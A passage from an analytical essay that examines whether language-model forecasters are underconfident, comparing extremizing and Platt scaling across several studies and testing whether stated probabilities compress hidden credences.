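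Murphy's correction also treats the differences between sources as shifts, fitting one slope for all sources and a separate intercept for each. An intercept moves all of a source's forecasts in the same direction, so it can't pull high forecasts down and low forecasts up. If the model's forecasts were too extreme on some sources and not extreme enough on others, each source would need its own slope. Murphy does not publish the fitted values, so it is unclear whether "overconfident" in his remark means too extreme or simply too high or too low.

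There is a good reason to expect different shifts. Murphy calculated how often different types of ForecastBench question resolved Yes:

| Type of question | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|
| Tenfold jump in a count of conflict events | 0% |
| New vaccine | 0% |
| Chess player's rating at least 1% higher | 1% |
| Any increase in a count of conflict events | 23% |
| US economic series higher | 42% |
| DBnomics series higher | 56% |
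| Share price higher | 58% |
| Swimming record still standing | 99% |

On questions like those about vaccines and swimming records, the status quo almost always holds, so any hedging makes the forecast worse. If a bot gives a tenfold jump in conflict a 20% chance, extremizing lowers this to 8% and improves the Brier score by about 0.033 when the jump doesn't happen. On share prices, all the methods Murphy compared did about as well as chance, so a good forecast stays close to the base rate. If a bot says 65% and the price rises 58% of the time, extremizing to 74.5% worsens the expected score by about 0.022.

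A bot could therefore look underconfident on a benchmark full of questions about records and vaccines, and overconfident on one full of questions about share prices, even if it approached every question the same way. For this reason alone, a coefficient fitted to one mix of questions may fail on another.

How much recalibration helps also depends on the model and on what is in the prompt. Murphy found no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro but small gains in preliminary tests of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. He measured them on the Brier Index, which is 100 · (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points when the prompt included the market price and 1.48 points when it did not. At a Brier score of 0.09, 1.48 points is an improvement of about 0.009. Adding an intercept for each source raised the gains to 0.98 and 1.80 points.

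The smaller gain with the market price makes sense, because a forecast that stays near a good market price has less error left to correct. But these figures don't show whether Kimi needed extremizing either, because Murphy reports only the improvement, not the slope.

### Low probabilities for scientific hypotheses

Igoe and colleagues report a much larger error, which they call systematic underconfidence. They gave models up to 16 experimental results and asked for the probability that a related biological hypothesis was true. Each hypothesis was that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a particular line of cancer cells, that the cells need a particular gene to grow, or that a genetic variant affects a human trait. The test set had 2,000 hypotheses of each kind, half of them true.

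The general-purpose models all scored worse than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25, even though they ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance. Igoe and colleagues then applied Platt scaling separately to each kind of hypothesis, fitting the slope and intercept on half the hypotheses and applying them to the other half.

| Model | Trained on outcomes | Brier score before | Brier score after | Improvement |
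|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, answering directly | No | 0.3336 | 0.2315 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | No | 0.2973 | 0.2148 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.2879 | 0.2055 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 0.2772 | 0.1997 | 0.077 |
| Ibis0, answering directly | Yes | 0.1933 | 0.1920 | 0.001 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | Yes | 0.2069 | 0.2062 | 0.001 |
| Ibis0, classifier | Yes | 0.1771 | 0.1706 | 0.007 |

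Qwen3 here is an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. The Ibis0 models are versions of it that Igoe and colleagues trained further on outcomes.

The improvements for the first four models did not come from extremizing, though they are more than ten times as large as those from extremizing the AIA Forecaster. Igoe and colleagues use "underconfident" to mean that the models' probabilities were too low, so hypotheses were true more often than those probabilities implied. Extremizing would have lowered most of these probabilities further.

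At least part of the error comes from how the researchers built the test. They deliberately raised the share of true hypotheses to 50%. In the source data, cancer cells need the gene in only 9.7% of the usable pairs of gene and cell line, and only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant effect.

Suppose a model were perfectly calibrated for pairs that occur at the natural rate of 9.7%. Choosing equal numbers of true and false hypotheses multiplies the odds of each by 0.903/0.097, or about 9.3. Hypotheses the model gave 10% would then be true 51% of the time, and those it gave 30% would be true 80% of the time. The model would look badly underconfident because the test had a different base rate. The right correction would be a slope of 1 and an intercept of about 2.2. A coefficient of √3 would instead lower the 10% forecasts to 2%.

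This is a simplification, because the researchers also excluded some genes and measurements, but the results for the two newest models fit it fairly well. The source for genetic variants is a catalogue of published findings, which contains many true associations. The average gap between Claude Opus 5's probabilities and the actual frequencies was 33 percentage points for drugs and 31 for gene dependency, but only 8 for genetic variants. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gaps were 33, 27 and 18 points. Qwen3 doesn't fit the pattern, because its gaps were 30, 25 and 26 points when it reasoned first.

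Igoe and colleagues also tried telling the models to start from a prior of 50%. This improved calibration only modestly and made the models worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. Either the wrong base rate was only part of the problem, or the models couldn't combine the right base rate with the evidence.

The fitted slopes would show whether the forecasts were also too close together, but Igoe and colleagues do not report them. The published scores don't show this either. For Claude Opus 5 on the drug hypotheses, the calibration part of the Brier score was 0.114. If all the forecasts were too low, a uniform shift of 33 points accounts for most of this (0.110). The remaining 0.004 comes from error in the spread, but it is a squared error, so it doesn't show the direction. On a linear approximation, the best correction could be to multiply each forecast's distance from the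 average forecast by about 0.7, if the forecasts were too spread out, or by about 1.6, if they were too close together.

### Overreacting to new evidence

The same study suggests that the models revised their probabilities too much in response to new results. Igoe and colleagues revealed the experimental results one at a time and asked for a new probability after each. Among cases in which the model had started from a similar probability, they compared the change in its log odds with the change that the outcomes justified. The ratio of the justified change to the model's change is 1 if the updates were the right size and below 1 if they were too large.

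Every model had a ratio below 1, and the highest was 0.89. Qwen3 answering directly had a ratio of 0.13, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were between those two values. A ratio of 0.13 means that when a result led the model to multiply its odds by 10, it should on average have multiplied them by only 1.35.

Random variation between answers accounts for some of this, since a change that is only noise is unrelated to the outcome. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that noise lowers the ratio. But one of their trained models, the classifier, always gives the same probability for the same evidence, and its ratio was still only 0.41.

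Murphy found something similar when he replaced the model's own updating with Bayes' rule. Gemini 3 Flash rated how typical each search result would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and Murphy converted the two ratings into a change in the log odds. Adding these changes at full strength gave too much weight to the evidence. The most accurate version multiplied them by 0.35, and for some other versions the best multiplier was 0.05 or less. This is partly because search results often repeat each other, so the same evidence was counted more than once. Murphy chose the multipliers on the same 80 questions he used for scoring, so their exact values are uncertain.

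The WorldAtlas run described earlier shows how large the changes can be. The agent started at 50% and dropped to 5% after its first search, reasoning that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after reading one more page.

Overreaction is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are cautious about everything, though a model may still hedge in its final answer, and the studies used different models and tasks. Correcting a forecaster that overreacts to each piece of evidence and starts from too low a base rate requires smaller updates and a positive intercept. Multiplying its log odds by √3 would instead enlarge every update and push its low forecasts even lower.

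### What training on outcomes changes

To test whether rewarding accuracy improves a model's probabilities, Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (p − o)². For the version that answers directly, the average gap between forecast and frequency fell from 31 percentage points to 3. The ratio for updates rose from 0.13 to 0.89, and the remaining difference from 1 could be due to chance.

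Platt scaling improved the trained model by only 0.001 because it had little calibration error left to correct. For the untrained models, Platt scaling easily removed most of the calibration error. After scaling, the average gap was 2.4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 for the trained model. The trained model still had a better Brier score because it was better at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

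However, half of the hypotheses were true in both training and testing, so the model could improve simply by learning that base rate. A further experiment suggests that this mattered. When Igoe and colleagues trained classifiers on two kinds of hypothesis and tested them on the third, the classifiers kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. They had learned what range of probabilities to use but not how to judge the new hypotheses. Igoe and colleagues point out that the shared 50% base rate may explain why calibration carried over.

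The experiment shows that training can greatly change the probabilities a model states, as the feedback explanation requires. But it doesn't show that human feedback caused the hedging. Before training on outcomes, Qwen3 was the released model, which had already been through later stages of training, and the study doesn't test the version from before those stages. Training on outcomes also made the model's updates smaller, though one would expect larger updates if its main fault had been caution.

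A direct test of whether human feedback causes hedging would compare three versions of one model: the original trained only to predict text, the model after human feedback, and the model after training on outcomes. All three would forecast the same future events at their natural frequencies, and researchers would fit a slope and an intercept to each version's forecasts. If human feedback causes hedging, the slope should be near 1 for the first version, clearly above 1 for the second and near 1 again for the third. Neither Alur and colleagues nor Igoe and colleagues make this comparison.

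### Status-quo prompts, rounding and failed runs

Some forecasting prompts tell the model to give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This can have much the same effect as extremizing. Suppose the instruction adds 0.5 to the log odds of things staying as they are. A 20% chance of change falls to 13%, and a 97% chance that a record survives rises to 98%. Both forecasts become more extreme. But a 70% chance of change falls to 59%, so the instruction makes confident forecasts of change less extreme.

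Builders who add such an instruction should therefore refit their coefficient. If the old coefficient was above 1 partly because the model gave too little weight to the status quo, keeping it would correct the same error twice.

Rounding is another possible reason for moderate forecasts, since models may produce familiar numbers such as 70% or 95% more often than others. Igoe and colleagues found that models that wrote their probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values in 13,056 forecasts. But the prompt asked for two decimal places, which allows only 101 values from 0 to 1, so this result alone doesn't show a strong tendency to round.

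Ordinary rounding has little effect on the Brier score. If a model rounds a well-calibrated forecast to the nearest multiple of w, its score rises by about w²/12 on average, which is 0.0002 for multiples of five percentage points and 0.0008 for multiples of ten. Rounding also moves forecasts away from 50% about as often as toward it. Near certainty, the effect is one-sided, because a model that never goes above 95% understates the probability of anything more likely than that. If such events happen 99% of the time, stopping at 95% adds 0.0016 per question to the Brier score. This is still much less than the AIA Forecaster gained from extremizing.

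Failed runs can distort the average more. In Murphy's system, a run that fails to return an answer counts as 50%. If four runs say 95% and one fails, the arithmetic mean is 86%. When Kimi K2.5 worked without a running summary of its evidence, it submitted an answer in only 6.2% of runs on market questions, so nearly all of its forecasts were automatic 50% entries. A slope fitted to averages that include these entries could be well above 1 even if the model's own answers were never too close to 50%. Leaving failed runs out of the average would fix this without extremizing.

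## Is the stated probability a compressed report of a more extreme credence?

So far, there is little evidence that language models state a uniformly compressed version of what they believe. Tests of coherence and choice can assess this idea, though accuracy scores can't, and the results mostly suggest more complicated errors.

On the compression hypothesis, a model has a credence c and states g(c). The function g keeps credences in the same order but moves each of them toward 50%. The version that matches the usual extremizing formula divides the log odds:

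g(c) = σ(logit(c)/α)

With α = √3, a model with a credence of 81% would state 70%, and multiplying the log odds of 70% by √3 would recover the 81%. Extremizing would then undo a distortion in the report, and the model's judgment would need no correction.

### Why outcomes cannot settle it

Suppose events that a model gives a 70% chance happen 80% of the time. The model may believe 70% when its evidence supports 80%, or it may believe 80% and state 70%. Both cases produce the same stated probabilities and outcomes, so the calibration curve is the same and extremizing helps equally.

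More outcomes would not help. The AIA Forecaster's best coefficient on ForecastBench was 2.27, which turns 70% into 87%. Each of these accounts fits that result:

| Credence behind a stated 70% | Coefficient that undoes the compression | State of the credences |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 (no compression) | Underconfident |
| 81% | √3 | Still underconfident |
| 87% | 2.27 | Calibrated |
| 93% | 3 | Overconfident |

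The fitted coefficient is the product of one coefficient for the report and another for the credence, and one can estimate only the product from outcomes. In the last row, the model's reported probabilities are much less extreme than its credences, even though the credences are themselves too extreme. One can read g off a calibration curve only by assuming that the credences are calibrated.

For a bot that only submits forecasts, it matters little whether the model's credence is more extreme than the probability it states, because the same extremizing formula improves the bot's score either way. It matters more if the model also acts on its beliefs. A model that states 70% but acts on 93% will take risks that its stated probability doesn't justify.

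### Do the probabilities of rival answers add up?

If exactly one of several answers must be right, coherent credences in them add up to 1. Compression breaks this. Take four answers with credences of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

| | Leading answer | Each of the other three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Stated, compressed by √3 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| After extremizing with √3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

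With three or more possible answers, this kind of compression always pushes the sum of the probabilities above 100%. If no credence exceeds 50%, compression raises every credence below 50% and lowers none. Ten equally likely answers, for example, would each rise from 10% to 22%, for a total of 220%. If one credence does exceed 50%, compression lowers it by as much as it would raise a single answer holding all the remaining probability. But when that remainder is split among several answers, they rise by more in total than the single answer would, so the sum still goes up.

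The probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 1 after this compression. For example, credences of 70% and 30% become 62% and 38%. If a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite don't add up to 1, the compression cannot be the cause. The cause could be random variation between runs or a tendency to give high probabilities to whatever the question names.

The test assumes that the model's credences are coherent, but its stated probabilities might add up to 1.28 because its credences do. Still, a model that accurately reported coherent but underconfident credences would pass without any adjustment, so the test can distinguish cases that outcomes can't.

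### Do extremized forecasts add up better?

Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to write rival answers to ForecastBench questions, and 369 sets passed an automated check. GPT-5.1 then forecast each answer separately. The error for a set is the squared difference between the sum of its forecasts and 1.

| Forecasts | Error for sets of rival answers | Error for an event and its opposite |
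|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 0.2237 | 0.0468 |
| Single runs, extremized with √3 | 0.2126 (−4.9%) | 0.0756 (+61%) |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1763 (−21%) | 0.0112 (−76%) |

An error of 0.2237 means the sums typically missed 1 by about 47 percentage points (root mean square). Extremizing removed less than a twentieth of the error, and averaging ten runs helped about four times as much. If GPT-5.1 had coherent credences and compressed them by √3, extremizing would have removed the whole error.

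Squared errors don't show whether the sums were too high or too low, but the earlier test in which Yuan and colleagues multiplied every forecast by the same factor k does. They also measured how far forecasts broke the rule that an event can't be more likely than another event it implies. That measure shrinks in proportion to k, and it fell by 4.9%, so k was about 0.951. If e is the original error for the sets and S is the sum of the forecasts in a set, the new error is

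k²e − 2k(1 − k) · (average S − 1) + (1 − k)²

The error fell to 0.1787, which implies that the average sum was about 1.28. The same calculation gives 1.03 for an event and its opposite.

Compression predicts that probabilities will sum to well above 1 for rival answers and close to 1 for opposites. The study found this pattern, which is its best evidence for compression. But other errors could produce the same averages. A model that treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no question might start too close to 50%, and the probability it states would then be its actual credence.

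The sums also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so a fair number were probably below 1. Extremizing moves those further from 1. For example, three answers at 20% each add up to 0.60, and a coefficient of √3 reduces the sum to 0.25. Extremizing can also move the sum further from 1 when two rival answers both exceed 50%. Forecasts of 70%, 60% and 10% add up to 1.40 before extremizing and 1.50 after. Compression alone can't produce either pattern from coherent credences.

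Random error explains part of the poor result. The effect of averaging ten runs suggests that it accounts for about 0.053 of the error for rival answers, or a quarter, compared with 85% of the error for opposites. If extremizing by √3 enlarged this random part by 61%, as it did the error for opposites, then the rest of the error fell from 0.171 to 0.128. That reduction of a quarter is larger than the overall 4.9%, but far from complete.

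The coefficient may also have been too large for GPT-5.1. Suppose there are eight equally likely answers and the model compresses its credences by only 1.2. The stated probabilities then add up to 1.32, and extremizing with √3 lowers the total to 0.45, well below 1. The results are therefore strong evidence against uniform compression by √3, but weaker evidence against milder uniform compression.

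A better test would be to choose the coefficient that brings the sums of ten-run means closest to 1, which can be done without knowing the outcomes. If the same coefficient also gave the best Brier score, compression would be a good explanation, because if the model's beliefs were merely underconfident, there would be no reason to expect the two coefficients to match.

Yuan and colleagues also trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading ten runs on the same question, without seeing the rival answers. This cut the error for rival answers by 57%. Much of the error could therefore be corrected one question at a time, but the correction had to use more than the stated probability.

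But coherence alone doesn't show that a method has recovered hidden credences. When GPT-5.1 saw the related questions together and had to satisfy the rules exactly, its forecasts became perfectly coherent, but its Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1577.

### Do models act on the numbers they state?

A model's choices between bets could show whether its credence is more extreme than the probability it states. Suppose it states 70%, and someone offers it a bet that wins 1 point if the event happens and loses 3 if it doesn't. The bet is worth taking if the probability is above 75%, so a model with a credence of 81% should accept. A model with a credence of 70% should refuse, and should accept the other side of the same bet. A model that avoids bets in general will refuse both sides. Offering both sides therefore helps to distinguish a compressed report from caution about bets.

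In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models to judge whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether players in the hidden-role game Werewolf were werewolves, and which condition in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. There were 500 cases of each kind. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for a numerical probability, two other ratings of likelihood and 13 decisions, all in separate prompts.

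Twelve of the decisions had a known threshold. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability was at least 20%, for example. Others offered a bet that won 4 points or lost 1, or penalized a missed case four times as heavily as a false alarm. Both imply the same threshold for someone who maximizes the expected result.

Compression makes a clear prediction here. A model that acts on c but states g(c) should switch when its stated probability reaches g of the threshold:

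| Threshold in the instructions | Stated probability at which a model compressing by √3 would switch |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 20% | 31% |
| 33% | 40% |

Smolin and Wilder estimated the switching points on the scale of the stated probabilities. They show these estimates for three models, and the switching points of the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, were closest to the instructed thresholds. This is evidence against strong compression in that model, though there could still be a small amount. All the thresholds were below 50%, so the test is not direct evidence about a stated 70%.

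Weaker models often required a higher probability when a decision was presented as a bet than when it was presented in another form with the same threshold. Compression would also raise these low thresholds, but equally for all three forms. Risk aversion or a reluctance to gamble better explains the difference.

The prompts asked for reasoning before each choice, so a model could have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold. Agreement between its choices and its stated probability would then show that it used the same number for both. If a credence is whatever functions as a probability in choices, that number is the model's credence, even if it is too moderate.

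In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for information that models use in decisions but leave out of their probabilities. Four model versions estimated the probability of a medical condition and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed it, ruled it out or declined to decide. If the probability reflects all the model's information about the condition, then once the probability is known, the model's decision should not help predict who has the condition.

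The decision added information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, but the amount varied widely. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of predictions by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and 15% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

Compression alone can't explain the extra information in the decision. If g preserves order and never gives two credences the same report, the report contains as much information as the credence. The extra information also remained after Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the probabilities, and extremizing could not supply it either. Random variation is a likely source. The decision came from a separate conversation, so it worked like a second run, which adds information about what the model tends to conclude.

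The reverse does not hold, because a model that compresses its credences could pass the same test. Yamin and colleagues make no assumption about how a model values different mistakes, so a model that acts at a stated 31% could be compressing a credence of 20% or could be more reluctant to act. Distinguishing the two requires a known threshold, like Smolin and Wilder's.

### Token probabilities

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. One could ask the model whether an event will happen, divide the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and compare the result with the probability the model states. If the result were 81% and the stated probability were 70%, the difference might look like compression.

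*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against reading token probabilities as the model's credences. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and must answer Yes or No will be right most often by always answering Yes. A model trained to answer correctly could therefore give "Yes" a probability near 100% without being that confident in the event. We should therefore often expect token probabilities to be more extreme than stated ones, even if the stated ones are not compressed.

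Studies of question answering conflict on whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities or the agreement among its sampled answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews results on both sides and adds that which measure does better can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers are identical. These studies provide little evidence about forecasts.

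Training can give the token "Yes" a clearer meaning. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model that gave its forecasts as the share of "Yes", and they rewarded it for low Brier scores. A 70% share from such a model is meant as a 70% forecast. If the share from a model without this training matched its stated probability across many questions, that would be some evidence that both reflect the same estimate. A mismatch would not show which one was closer to the model's credence.

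Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, instead averaged all the numbers that GPT-4o might state, weighting each by its token probability. If the model would state 60% with probability 0.5, 70% with probability 0.3 and 80% with probability 0.2, the forecast is 67%. Averaging can make the forecast less random than a single answer, but it can't reveal a credence more extreme than every number the model might state.

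Soru and Marshall's system scored 0.186 on 72 events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o on its own. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tokens, because they also supplied recent news and trends and recalibrated the forecasts using other events from their dataset.

### Internal probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. A probe for forecasts might give 81% when the model's stated probability is 70%.

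Yamin and colleagues point out that such probes usually need labelled examples, which bring in outside information. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the outcomes of past questions. If events that the model gives a 70% probability happen 81% of the time, the probe can learn to output 81%, just as Platt scaling can, even if nothing in the model represents that number.

A probe would be more convincing if researchers trained it on statements that the model already reliably classifies as true or false, then used it to forecast future events without refitting. Researchers could also alter the activations that the probe reads. It would be good evidence for compression if this moved the model's bets to match the probe's probabilities but moved the stated probabilities by less. If the probe's probabilities, the bets and the stated probabilities all agreed, there would be little reason to suspect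 a hidden credence.

### Asking in another form

A model that habitually hedges when it gives a number might not do so in another answer format. Smolin and Wilder asked models for a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the range that contained the probability. For the best models, the number alone provided over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. But their main measure of performance depends only on whether the predictions rank cases correctly. Compression preserves ranks, so this result shows that the number is informative, but not that it is on the right scale.

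Yamin and colleagues told the models that they would be scored by squared error, which rewards an honest probability. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original prompt. This is some evidence that the two models weren't hedging deliberately, but it isn't evidence against hedging as a trained habit.

Another approach is to ask for the same probability indirectly. Suppose a model believes that a bill has an 80% chance of passing a committee, a 90% chance of becoming law if it does, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. If the model compressed all these credences by dividing their log-odds by √3, it would state 65% for the overall chance, but its other three answers would imply 61%.

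*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests seven recent models on this rule, using problems with known answers and fictional versions of factual claims. Two models were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average. Three had errors that persisted when the wording changed and differed from item to item. The first two models' small errors may leave little room for strong compression, but the error that compression causes depends on the probabilities involved and can be zero. The problems also did not include forecasts of real events, where hedging may be more common.

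### Other explanations of moderate judgments

Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people, who tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Zhang and Maloney (2012), in *Ubiquitous Log Odds*, describe many such judgments as a linear distortion of log odds:

logit(r) = γ · logit(p) + (1 − γ) · logit(p₀)

Here p is the true probability, r is the judgment and p₀ is the point that the distortion leaves unchanged. With p₀ = 50% and γ = 1/√3, the equation describes the compression discussed so far. But it relates judgments to true probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the distortion occurs in the belief or in the report.

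Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow probability theory but make random errors in recalling evidence. To judge an event's probability, a person recalls a number of cases and counts those in which the event happened. If each case has a chance d of being misread, the average judgment is

(1 − d) · p + d · (1 − p) = (1 − 2d) · p + d

Misreadings pull the judgment toward 50%, because when most cases are positive, there are more positives to mistake for negatives than negatives to mistake for positives. Averaging many judgments would not correct this, since they all have the same bias.

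The Bayesian Sampler, from Zhu, Sanborn and Chater's 2020 paper of that name, leads to nearly the same formula for a different reason. A person imagines N cases, in S of which the event happens, and estimates its probability as (S + β)/(N + 2β), where β represents prior expectations. With β = 1, this is the rule for the coin of unknown bias. On this view, it is sensible to give a moderate answer after imagining only a few cases. The average estimate is again (1 − 2d) · p + d, with d = β/(N + 2β).

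Under both theories, an event and its opposite add up to 1 on average, and k rival answers add up to 1 + (k − 2)d. With d = 0.14, the sum for four answers is 1.28, the same as in the example of compression by √3. The theories differ mainly near certainty:

| Underlying probability | Compressed by √3 in log odds | Random misreading or sampling, d = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 64% |
| 90% | 78% | 79% |
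| 99% | 93% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 86% |

With d = 0.14, the average judgment cannot exceed 86%. The AIA Forecaster's o3 stated 97% for the swimming record, so a fixed d of that size doesn't fit it well. The log-odds version has no such limit.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied this research to language models. They found that models' judgments often broke the rules of probability in ways similar to people's. When a model judged the same event repeatedly, its answers varied most for mid-range probabilities and least near 0% and 100%, as people's answers do. They suggest that next-word prediction involves implicit Bayesian inference, which they compare with the Bayesian Sampler.

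The pattern of variation only slightly favours the sampler, because any forecast confined between 0% and 100% has less room to vary near the ends. Equal random errors in log odds would produce a similar curve. The curve's exact shape is more informative, because as the forecast goes from 50% to 90%, the variance should fall by about 64% if it comes from counting sampled cases and by about 87% if it comes from small, equal errors in log odds.

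The sampler also links the variation between runs to the amount of compression. With β = 1, stretching the forecasts by √3 would be the right correction only if each run used about 2.7 imagined cases. Runs on questions near 50% would then have a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the AIA Forecaster's runs averaged 7 to 8 points. A larger β could reconcile the figures, but then the compression would come mostly from the prior and little from the small sample.

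### Is there a credence to recover?

All these explanations assume that the model has an underlying probability, which a sceptic can deny. A stated probability may be only text that resembles a forecast, produced separately from whatever the model writes when it has to choose. If so, extremizing may still improve the score, but it isn't recovering a hidden number. The rival answers whose probabilities add up to a total 47 points away from 1 seem to support the sceptic.

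One reply is that people's judgments are incoherent too, and we still attribute beliefs to them. On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if attributing the belief and some rationality to it predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder tested this by inferring one number per case from some of a model's answers and using it to predict the others. For the strongest models, this number predicted the other answers well, even for types of decision and subjects absent from the data used to fit the method. Inferring two numbers per case did not improve the predictions.

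This is good evidence against the claim that the strongest models' reports and choices are unrelated. The evidence is less strong for the weaker models, whose answers were harder to predict and whose thresholds changed with the wording. It doesn't establish that the hidden number is more extreme than the stated one, because the method uses the stated probabilities to set the hidden number's scale. The evidence on scale comes from the thresholds.

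The credence may also belong to a single run and not to the model as a whole, since each run seems to form its own estimate partly by reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Google's Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek-V3.2 each write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

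If each run reports a compressed version of its credence, a bot should extremize the runs before averaging them. In the earlier example of runs at 60%, 80% and 90%, extremizing each with √3 gives 67%, 92% and 98%, which average 85%. Extremizing the mean of the original three, as the AIA Forecaster does, gave 89%, which is more extreme than the average of the credences it is supposed to recover.
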